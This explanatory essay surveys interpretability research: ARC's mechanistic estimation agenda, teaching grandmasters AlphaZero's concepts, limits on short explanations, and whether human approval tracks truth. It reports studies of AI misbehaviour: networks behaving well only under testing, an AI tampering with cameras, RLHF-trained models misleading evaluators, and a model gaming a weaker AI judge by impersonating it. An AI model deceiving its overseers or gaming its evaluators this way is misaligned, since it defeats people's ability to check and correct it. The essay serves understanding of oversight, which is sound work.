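ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces a network's behaviour from its structure, while sampling assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) turns this into a rule against ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, and applies it to every component of the network as well as to the whole.

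For example, suppose a network takes strings of 20 bits as input, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs. A simple argument gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would add up the hundred 1s, count the other outputs as 0 on average, and return about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is far too low. ARC thinks that in that case there must be a short explanation of why the network always outputs 1, and that the estimator may return 1 only if it is given this explanation.

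The estimator can choose at random which inputs to examine, but it must not treat them as representative of the rest. This caution makes more sense for a network that might behave well only during testing than for an ordinary one, where it seems unreasonable.

Without the context c, the explanation π could consist of only the network's average output, and G could meet both numerical conditions by copying this number, without using any of the network's structure. The full principle prevents this because π must be fixed before c is chosen at random, and each c can have a different answer. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible answers, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the weights. A short explanation can still work for every c if it describes how the network computes its output.

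The principle is only that a good explanation exists, which is of little use unless someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, *train and explain*, in which another algorithm tracks training and builds up π as the weights change. This algorithm can take at most a constant factor more time than training. If the two took equal time, producing the explanation would double the total computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

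Neither version requires G to check that π is true. ARC accepts this because an explanation may have to report things that G couldn't confirm in the time available. For example, it may report that the training process tried many networks and kept one whose average output is, by chance, much larger than its structure would suggest. In the train-and-explain version, the estimates would be accurate on average over training runs, even if nobody could verify a particular explanation. A version that required verification would have to give G extra time in proportion to the number of weights, and ARC doubts that this would be feasible.

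These explanations are therefore formal but not certified. A wrong π could make a dangerous network look safe, whereas a wrong explanation in a compact proof can only weaken the bound.

### Estimating random networks without running them

ARC's strongest result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, which haven't been trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output over random inputs, without running it on any of them. The algorithm needs no explanation π, because the weights have no learned structure to describe.

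The method is *cumulant propagation*. *Cumulants* are statistics that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how quantities vary together. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), for which they are all zero.

The inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so all their cumulants are known at the start. The algorithm then works through the network layer by layer. It can directly calculate how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants. The ReLUs are harder, so it approximates each one by a sum of polynomials and uses the sums to estimate the cumulants of the ReLUs' outputs. It keeps cumulants only up to some order K, since tracking all of them would be impractical. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are its estimates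 of the average outputs.

This works because the covariance between two different neurons in a wide random network is small, typically shrinking in proportion to 1/√n as the width n grows. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink, so the algorithm needs special handling for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When the researchers removed this handling and a related refinement, the error no longer fell as the networks became wider.

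Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each of the 1/ε² runs involves multiplying by n × n tables of weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε² for the same order of squared error. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLUs, although the researchers believe they could extend it. It also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², and it guarantees the error only on average over random weights.

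The experiments did use ReLUs. The researchers compared the algorithm's estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that with four hidden layers, they in some cases achieved the same error as sampling with fewer than 1/100 of the operations. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4, though the theory predicts that they would outperform it again at greater widths. The comparison counts operations rather than running time, and the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise them.

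The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. In one experiment, the algorithm estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold, using about as many operations as sampling 5,695 inputs. With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's error stayed under 30% of the typical probability even for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it beat all the alternatives tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

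The algorithm can also help with training, because its estimates show how a small change in the weights would affect the average error. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used it to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The training worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The hope is that this kind of training could teach a model to avoid a rare disaster that never appears in its training examples.

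### Trained networks remain unsolved

None of this yet applies to trained networks, the ones people need to understand. Cumulant propagation starts from a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it. Training can make particular higher-order departures important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and the inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation after each step of training.

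In 2025, ARC tried a limited version of this on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights had been trained. It wanted the explanation to include tables of coefficients describing the function the network had learned. ARC believed it could learn these tables alongside training, but it still had to calculate the average output from them, which involves an infinite sum. Brute force was enough if the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. Otherwise, ARC needed a more efficient method, and it reported substantial progress towards one but no solution.

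The 2026 accounts don't report one either. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained to perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC examines three of them closely and fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

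Even the work on random networks is incomplete, as ARC acknowledges in its announcement of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve on its algorithms. jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* describes the task as estimating the outputs of random networks with 32 layers and a width of 256, for more than $150,000 in prizes. These networks are much deeper than the eight-layer ones on which ARC's algorithms had already begun to perform poorly.

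ARC had earlier tested different methods on trained language models, with mixed results. Hilton describes experiments on small transformers, with one to four layers, in which each method had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular word, such as "tree", as its most likely output. The researchers chose words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method roughly as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

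The best method that used the model's internals split each final activation into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. It could then recombine them across samples, so 1,000 samples yielded a million combinations. This beat ordinary sampling, but the most accurate methods were forms of *importance sampling*, which choose inputs that make the rare event more likely and then correct for that choice. Hilton still expects methods based on internals to have more potential, because a capable model may be able to recognise artificial inputs. The experiments don't settle this, because their best internal method used only the last layer.

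### Objections to ARC's agenda

A former ARC researcher has made some of the most detailed objections. One is to ARC's *no-coincidence principle*, the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. Mathematicians generally expect the Hadamard conjecture, which is about square tables of 1s and −1s, to be true, but the ARC team couldn't find a simple argument for it. To keep the principle, ARC has to suppose that the conjecture is false or that its explanation is still undiscovered. The principle is hard to refute because someone could always find a missing explanation later. Also, no one has created a general formal language for heuristic arguments like the ones logicians created for proofs.

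In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that researchers in mathematics and physics are often surprised by the result of a computation, but in essentially every case they have eventually understood it well enough to predict it approximately. He sees trained networks as more complex than other computations but not different in kind. This record is a reason to think explanations of trained networks exist, though it consists of phenomena that people could study by hand.

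A second objection is that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The full explanation would involve an American election and can't be found in the weights. But if ARC accepts such patterns as brute facts, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact too, because a deceptive model would fit that pattern in every test.

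ARC answers by separating facts about the world from facts about the model's computation. As Winer points out, nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so ARC is willing to learn this from samples. Training has shaped the model to look good to people and may have shaped it to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. The model's good behaviour results from its computation, so it needs a mechanistic explanation. ARC also prefers to take only simple facts as given, and "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

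The distinction is reasonable in principle, but a language model's weights mix its knowledge of the world with its methods of reasoning. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of the problem. ARC has mostly studied small algorithmic tasks, where the problem doesn't arise because the inputs come from a known distribution.

The search for explanations might also waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm rewarded for finding deeper explanations might use up its computing budget trying to rediscover Newton's theory before it reaches anything related to deception. In 2025, ARC had no good method for deciding what to explain first. It now thinks it can avoid the choice by having π describe all the structure that training puts into the model, while the estimator works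 out unstructured details as it needs them, as in the circuit where only ten inputs mattered. The drawback is that the explanation must then cover everything the model has learned.

Explanations that refer to an AI's goals may not distinguish good behavior from bad. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and its owners want to know why the cameras keep showing the diamond in place. The explanation "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" fits an AI that protects the diamond and one that has tampered with the cameras equally well. ARC has hoped to tell such cases apart with *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which would flag a good result that came about for an unusual reason. According to Winer, nobody has managed to state this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

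Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would not reveal how it works, so ARC wants to watch the structure form during training. This plan also has a practical weakness. A company may build a new model by further training an old one, when it is too late to watch the original training, and it might then have to start again from scratch.

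### How likely ARC thinks it is to succeed

Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. ARC hopes that a process similar to training could find the explanation with a similar amount of compute. Christiano considers this bet much riskier and puts its chances at "less than 50-50".

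Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about their behaviour that can't be answered by sampling. The former researcher who raised the objections puts the chance near zero. Neither number was calculated. Christiano has an obvious stake in the project, but he still expects it to fall short of these goals.

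He thinks the work is worthwhile because he sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the agenda fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, because its technical claims are now specific enough to test.

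## Whether people can learn what a superhuman model knows

ARC accepts explanations that nobody can read because it expects networks to be too complex for people to understand. When a model outperforms every person at its task, there is a more specific argument against readable explanations:

1. The model does better than people partly because it uses concepts they don't have.
2. People can't learn some of these concepts, however good the teaching.
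3. Some of the concepts that people can't learn affect behaviour that they need explained.

If all three claims are true, any explanation people can read will leave out or distort something important. The most direct evidence comes from chess. Programs have long outplayed the best people, and researchers have tried to teach grandmasters what one of those programs had learned.

### Playing better without new concepts

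*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: calculating more, reasoning in new ways with familiar knowledge, and having knowledge that people lack. Early chess engines relied on human knowledge and owed their strength to examining far more variations than any player could. A full explanation of one of their moves might include millions of variations, but a club player could follow each one. Superhuman performance alone therefore doesn't show that a model has new concepts.

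AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a better candidate because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can still be recovered from the network's activations. That method looked for human concepts, so it was more likely to find them than anything else. But a second method, which didn't start from human labels, also found several factors that people could interpret.

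To look for knowledge beyond what humans have, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions that each set's activations covered in each layer. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In another, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The two sets of positions were about equally varied, so the variety of positions doesn't explain the difference.

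The result suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, but the number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts. The comparison also measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, not what the players knew. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Finding a concept without a label

The team then tried to extract particular concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes the method in more detail. The team assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, and wrote this direction as a vector v with one number for each activation in a layer. To find v without human labels, they used the choices AlphaZero made during its search.

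Suppose AlphaZero considers two lines of play and picks one. If a concept explains the choice, the concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected one. The researchers therefore look for a vector that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into the rejected line. Sometimes the point of a plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and then the inequality runs the other way. The researchers leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They add further rejected lines that branch off later, which rules out more vectors. Among the vectors that remain, they favour those with few nonzero entries, because they define a concept as a unit of knowledge without irrelevant information.

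They checked the method on concepts people had already labelled. In one late layer, the inequalities held on 99% of unseen examples for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish. Pushing the network's activations towards a strategic theme also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some of these directions affect its play.

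To find advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This still produced many candidate concepts that were already familiar or applied to just one position, so the researchers added two filters.

The first filter was *teachability*. For each concept, the researchers collected positions, called prototypes, that satisfied its inequalities. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set, they played the concept's positions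 as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

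No person had judged any of the concepts up to this point. A set of examples passed the teachability filter if a network learned from it. That makes the filter objective, but it also means the grandmasters saw only concepts that at least one network had already learned.

### Four grandmasters before and after the lesson

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, although the results don't link scores to names. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers never named or described the concepts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

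| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 or 16 | 6 |

The 2025 version gives player 4's second score as 7 out of 15, but 7 out of 16 fits both the reported gain and the 44% in the 2023 version. If 7 out of 16 is right, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, a normalized gain of about 28%. This is a simulatability test because the players were predicting a model's output on new inputs.

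One of the more successful lessons shows how difficult the players' task was. In a puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

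The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards. Provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines such ideas and when it uses them.

Another lesson, on a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material, failed. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the puzzles but missed some of the finer points. Afterwards, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because one reply seemed to let Black keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, that reply left a rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to material and king safety, and that this concept may need more examples.

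### What four players can show

All four players improved, which would happen about one time in 16 if the lessons had no effect and each player was as likely to get worse as to get better. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. But the standard error can't be below about 0.3 for eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The evidence for an improvement is reasonable but much weaker than the published figure implies.

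More importantly, the study can't show what caused the improvement. It had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then took the same final test. The players may have learned the specific concepts, or just that the natural move in these puzzles is usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players look for surprising moves anyway and so should be harder to influence. The final test may also have been easier for some players, because the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player saw so few. When the researchers taught concepts to neural networks, they did include such a comparison, and lessons on a concept helped more than lessons on random positions. This makes it more plausible that the grandmasters also learned the concepts, but doesn't establish it.

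The scores may also understate what the players learned. In their comments during the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, which counted as a wrong answer.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind could only weaken the argument against readable explanations. The argument requires only that people can't learn some concepts, and teaching them 13 that a network had already learned leaves thousands untested. The failures don't support the argument either, because four examples and a limited amount of time are too little teaching to show that a concept can't be learned. Schut and colleagues also chose learners who were among the best players in the world, partly because AlphaZero's ideas might lie just beyond what they already knew. An auditor who has to approve the system may be unable to learn a concept that Kramnik can learn from four examples.

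People can learn a concept without being able to explain it. The players learned from examples, and the researchers' own descriptions of the concepts are tentative. The researchers say it isn't obvious what the puzzles in the successful lesson have in common, so they compared the lesson's concept vector with those of known concepts. They found the strongest links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. If someone wrote "AlphaZero wanted more space" under the bishop move, the explanation would be readable and not quite false, but it would leave out the reason for going to g5 first. So the study gives some evidence that people can learn new concepts from a superhuman model, but very little that anyone can put those concepts into words.

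### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

An *alien concept* is one that a model uses and people don't have, either because they haven't learned it yet or because they never could. The argument against readable explanations holds only if they never could. The *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand the explanations that matter, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. The principle can be true even if AlphaZero has concepts no player has had, as long as players can learn the important ones.

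*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues for taking seriously the stronger possibility that an AI has internal distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. It calls these *xeno-representations* and distinguishes them from weaker ways in which an AI might be alien. An AI could have superhuman abilities that people recognise, goals that people don't share but can describe, or scientific ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. None of these requires a concept that people are incapable of forming.

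Their formal argument compares the number of possible properties with the number of possible descriptions. Any description in words or symbols is a finite string, so all descriptions can be put in a numbered list. An idealised space of internal states has too many possible properties for any such list, so some properties have no description.

This is true, but we can conclude little about real networks from it. A network runs on a computer with finite precision, and its program and weights are a finite description of everything it computes. Any distinction it uses therefore has at least one finite description, though perhaps not one a person could follow. Pierucci and colleagues accept that their argument covers only possible properties. They say it is an empirical question whether trained models use any that lie beyond human concepts, and they sketch experiments to investigate it.

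They argue more persuasively that existing research would tend to miss such representations. To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples, so they have to decide in advance what to look for. Other common methods start from a list of visual concepts or a written description of a personality trait. Researchers have used these methods to find truthfulness, refusal, sentiment and many other familiar concepts inside language models. These findings show that models have many human concepts, but they aren't evidence that models have few others.

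Pierucci and colleagues also separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might be able to locate a pattern of activations, tell when it is present, alter it and predict the effect on the output without being able to say what it means. Before anyone looked at the puzzles, the directions that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero had been identified but not interpreted. Pierucci and colleagues suggest studying representations this way first and asking afterwards whether they can be translated into terms people understand.

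Gurnee and colleagues describe the *J-space* of language models, the set of internal representations positioned to influence what a model goes on to say. It makes up only a specific part of the model's internal activity, which suggests that models don't readily put everything they represent into words. People might still be able to understand the rest, since they also do many things they can't easily describe, such as recognising a face.

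It would be hard to show that a representation has no human counterpart. If researchers can't describe it, perhaps nobody could, or perhaps they haven't found the right words. The definition of a xeno-representation makes this harder because it refers to "the human conceptual repertoire", which changes. AlphaZero's way of combining a provoked pawn with a later queen sacrifice might have qualified as a xeno-representation before the grandmasters' lesson, but it no longer does if the lesson worked.

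### Coining words for what a model knows

Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, has long argued that people can extend their vocabulary. Most interpretability research tries to describe what machines know using only the concepts that machines and people share. Kim and her colleagues want to expand what people know instead. They note that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one, so a new concept may need a new word. In the chess experiment, they avoided this problem by teaching with examples.

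In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim proposed coining such words for use between people and language models. They demonstrated this with one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues, explains the method. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word and train only its numbers, on examples of the concept, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They did this for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and using the new words in prompts then produced the corresponding behaviour.

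The researchers also asked the model what each new word meant. For the word trained on incorrect answers, it described a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. Such a description could be plausible but wrong, so the researchers tested it by substituting it for the new word in a prompt and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some descriptions passed even though people saw no apparent connection between their wording and the concept. The researchers call these *machine-only synonyms*.

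These experiments show that a new word can give people a reliable way to refer to something inside a model. They don't show that people can learn alien concepts, because the researchers chose concepts they already understood, such as length and flattery. The machine-only synonyms suggest that learning alien concepts could be difficult, since the model treated two expressions as similar for reasons that people couldn't see. People can also have a name for a concept without understanding it. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, the new word identifies a representation, which people still have to interpret.

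Examples from human languages are somewhat encouraging. Pierucci and colleagues point out that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English uses one word for both. English speakers can still learn to tell the shades apart without having the two words. But this only slightly extends a sense that people already have, and it is uncertain how far the comparison applies to a distinction that a model draws using thousands of activations.

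### A theorem about short explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, reach a similar conclusion to the argument against readable explanations without assuming anything about alien concepts. They prove that four conditions can't all hold together:

- the environment is complex
- the model performs well in it
- people can read the explanation
- the explanation is completely faithful to the model

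Readability is difficult to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with shortness. They claim only that a readable explanation must be fairly short, so if no short explanation exists, no readable one does either. To support this, they give rough limits on how much a person can read and memorise. Someone who read English non-fiction day and night at a typical speed would take in about 4 billion bits a year. The weights of a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, come to 28 billion bits even at four bits each, or seven years of such reading. The world record for memorising the digits of π is only about 233,000 bits.

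The other conditions also get exact definitions. An explanation e is *completely faithful* if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. Performance depends on Q(y|x), the probability that the model gives to the right output y for an input x. For complexity, Suzuki and Wang use *conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, C(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Their result is

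−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed to store one character, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for averages over inputs and outputs.

The proof treats an explanation as a way of compressing data. If people know the probability of every output, they can give short codes to likely outputs and longer codes to unlikely ones. An output with probability 1/1024 needs about 10 bits. Someone who has the explanation and the code for y can reconstruct y with a fixed decoding program. The explanation, code and decoder together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The second logarithm in the inequality allows for marking where the explanation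 ends, and c includes the length of the decoder.

Suppose the shortest program for an output is a million bits long, and the model predicts the output well enough to encode it in 1,000 bits. Ignoring the smaller terms, a completely faithful explanation of the model must contain at least 999,000 bits. A worse model could have a shorter explanation, because the code would contain more of the information.

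An unpredictable environment doesn't by itself require a long explanation. A long series of coin flips usually has no short program, but no model can predict it, so the code is about as long as the series, and "each result is equally likely" completely explains the best possible model. The theorem matters when the model can predict outputs that have no short program. For example, a model that can recite a telephone directory needs an explanation about as long as the directory, even though people already understand names and numbers.

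### What the theorem leaves open

The inequality is weaker than the informal statement of the four conditions suggests. A program can always print y directly, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. The bound therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output, and for a chess move or a yes-or-no decision it requires almost nothing. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to explanations of the whole model by noting that these must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input, but this bound has the same limit.

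There are ways to strengthen the bound. Suzuki and Wang note that adding the model's internal states to the output makes the output much longer. One can also treat a long series of questions and answers as one input and one output. A single explanation of the model would then have to account for all the answers, so the bound could grow with the series.

Applying the theorem to real models also requires assuming that their environment is complex enough. Nobody can measure this complexity because nobody can calculate C(y|x) in general. Suzuki and Wang think human language is complex enough because no method produced good text before large language models did. They call this a hypothesis that further experience with AI will have to test.

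The theorem also covers only complete faithfulness. It doesn't apply to an explanation that gives probabilities to within 1%, or one that covers only how a model decides whether to refuse a request. Suzuki and Wang leave such explanations to future work and conclude that researchers should aim to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. In some cases, people could instead accept a worse model that they can explain completely. For governance, they advise assuming that explanations will always be incomplete.

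Almost every explanation in use is partial. For example, "because of x1 and x2" gives a sufficient reason for one loan decision without describing the whole model. So the theorem supports part of the argument against readable explanations, that they leave something out, but it doesn't show that the missing part matters.

### Too long or too hard

An explanation can be unreadable because it is too long, even if every part is easy, as with a telephone directory or a rule with a thousand simple conditions. The theorem is about this problem. A short explanation can also be hard to grasp, which is the problem in the chess experiment. AlphaZero's calculations for a puzzle fit on a few lines, and a world-class player could still fail to apply the idea afterwards.

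AlphaZero illustrates the difference. It learned from self-play alone, so the training program, the rules of chess and one short starting number, called a seed, would be enough to recreate it exactly if its training run had generated all its random numbers from that seed and performed every step in a fixed order. Together they would be a completely faithful explanation under Suzuki and Wang's definition, which places no limit on computing time. They would also be far shorter than a list of the network's weights. But someone could read them in full and still not know why AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5.

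People can deal with an explanation that is too long by dividing it among themselves, searching it by computer or reading only the part they need. If a concept is too hard, splitting up the text won't help, but better examples or more time might. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds.

New vocabulary can help with both, because a word that people have learned can stand for a long description. But it doesn't get around the theorem. Suzuki and Wang fix in advance the program that interprets an explanation, so a dictionary of new words made for one model would count towards the length of that model's explanation. People would still have to learn the dictionary, but only once.

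### When the missing concept matters

AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas affect the result of a game. In one of the study's examples, most players would continue attacking the king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage. A player has to understand the idea behind the queen move to see why it is good.

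Other questions can be answered without learning what the model knows. An official can check that AlphaZero follows the rules of chess without understanding its strategy. Some of the differences between how AlphaZero and people play also have little to do with concepts. AlphaZero doesn't get tired and has no reason to finish a game quickly, whereas people often choose a simpler route to a win because it carries less risk of a mistake. An explanation can describe these differences in ordinary words.

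Pierucci and colleagues worry about a model whose dangerous behaviour depends on a distinction that nobody is monitoring. Safety researchers look for deception, manipulation, power seeking and other categories that people have already defined. A model could pass all these checks and still act on a distinction outside them. Groups of AI agents might also develop such distinctions together, while their written messages reveal only part of what they are responding to.

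The harm would usually be easy to describe, even if its cause were not. If researchers could trace the harm to a pattern of activations, they could monitor or suppress the pattern without knowing what it meant. But they would have to see the harm first, or at least provoke it in a test. Without understanding the pattern, they would have little basis for predicting what else might trigger it.

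## Whether human approval tracks truth when the explainer is more capable

A reader can understand every sentence of an explanation and still be unable to tell whether it is true. This is likely when the author is better at convincing people than they are at checking its claims. The author is often the model being explained, so a more capable model may write explanations that are harder to judge, even if it uses only concepts that people have.

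### Keeping the explanation that people like best

Suppose a model drafts several explanations of one decision, and a developer keeps the draft that readers rate highest, picking at random if drafts tie. Say 80% of the drafts are faithful. A faithful draft has to report what the model did, however odd, so readers give top marks to only 10% of these. An unfaithful draft can offer whatever reason sounds most natural, so readers give top marks to half of these.

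| Drafts to choose from | Chance that the winner has top marks | Chance that the winner is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 80% |
| 3 | 45% | 68% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99% | 45% |

Choosing the draft that readers rate highest can make the chosen explanation less faithful, even if the model intends no deception. Selection helps only if readers can recognise a faithful explanation and prefer it. For example, if they gave top marks to half of the faithful drafts and only a tenth of the unfaithful ones, the winner of ten drafts would be faithful 95% of the time.

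Developers apply similar pressure when they train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concludes that this training taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers instead trained models on a reward for correct answers alone, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because this training did nothing to improve them, and evaluators tended to answer "unsure".

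In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the model's accuracy fell. The model had learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, the impersonation rate had reached about 90%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

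The researchers could see accuracy fall because mathematics problems have an answer key. No such key exists for explanations of a large network, so a developer who trained a model on readers' approval would see the ratings improve and might not know when the explanations started getting worse.

### How well AI persuades people

The best evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

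| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's additional change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by about four points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

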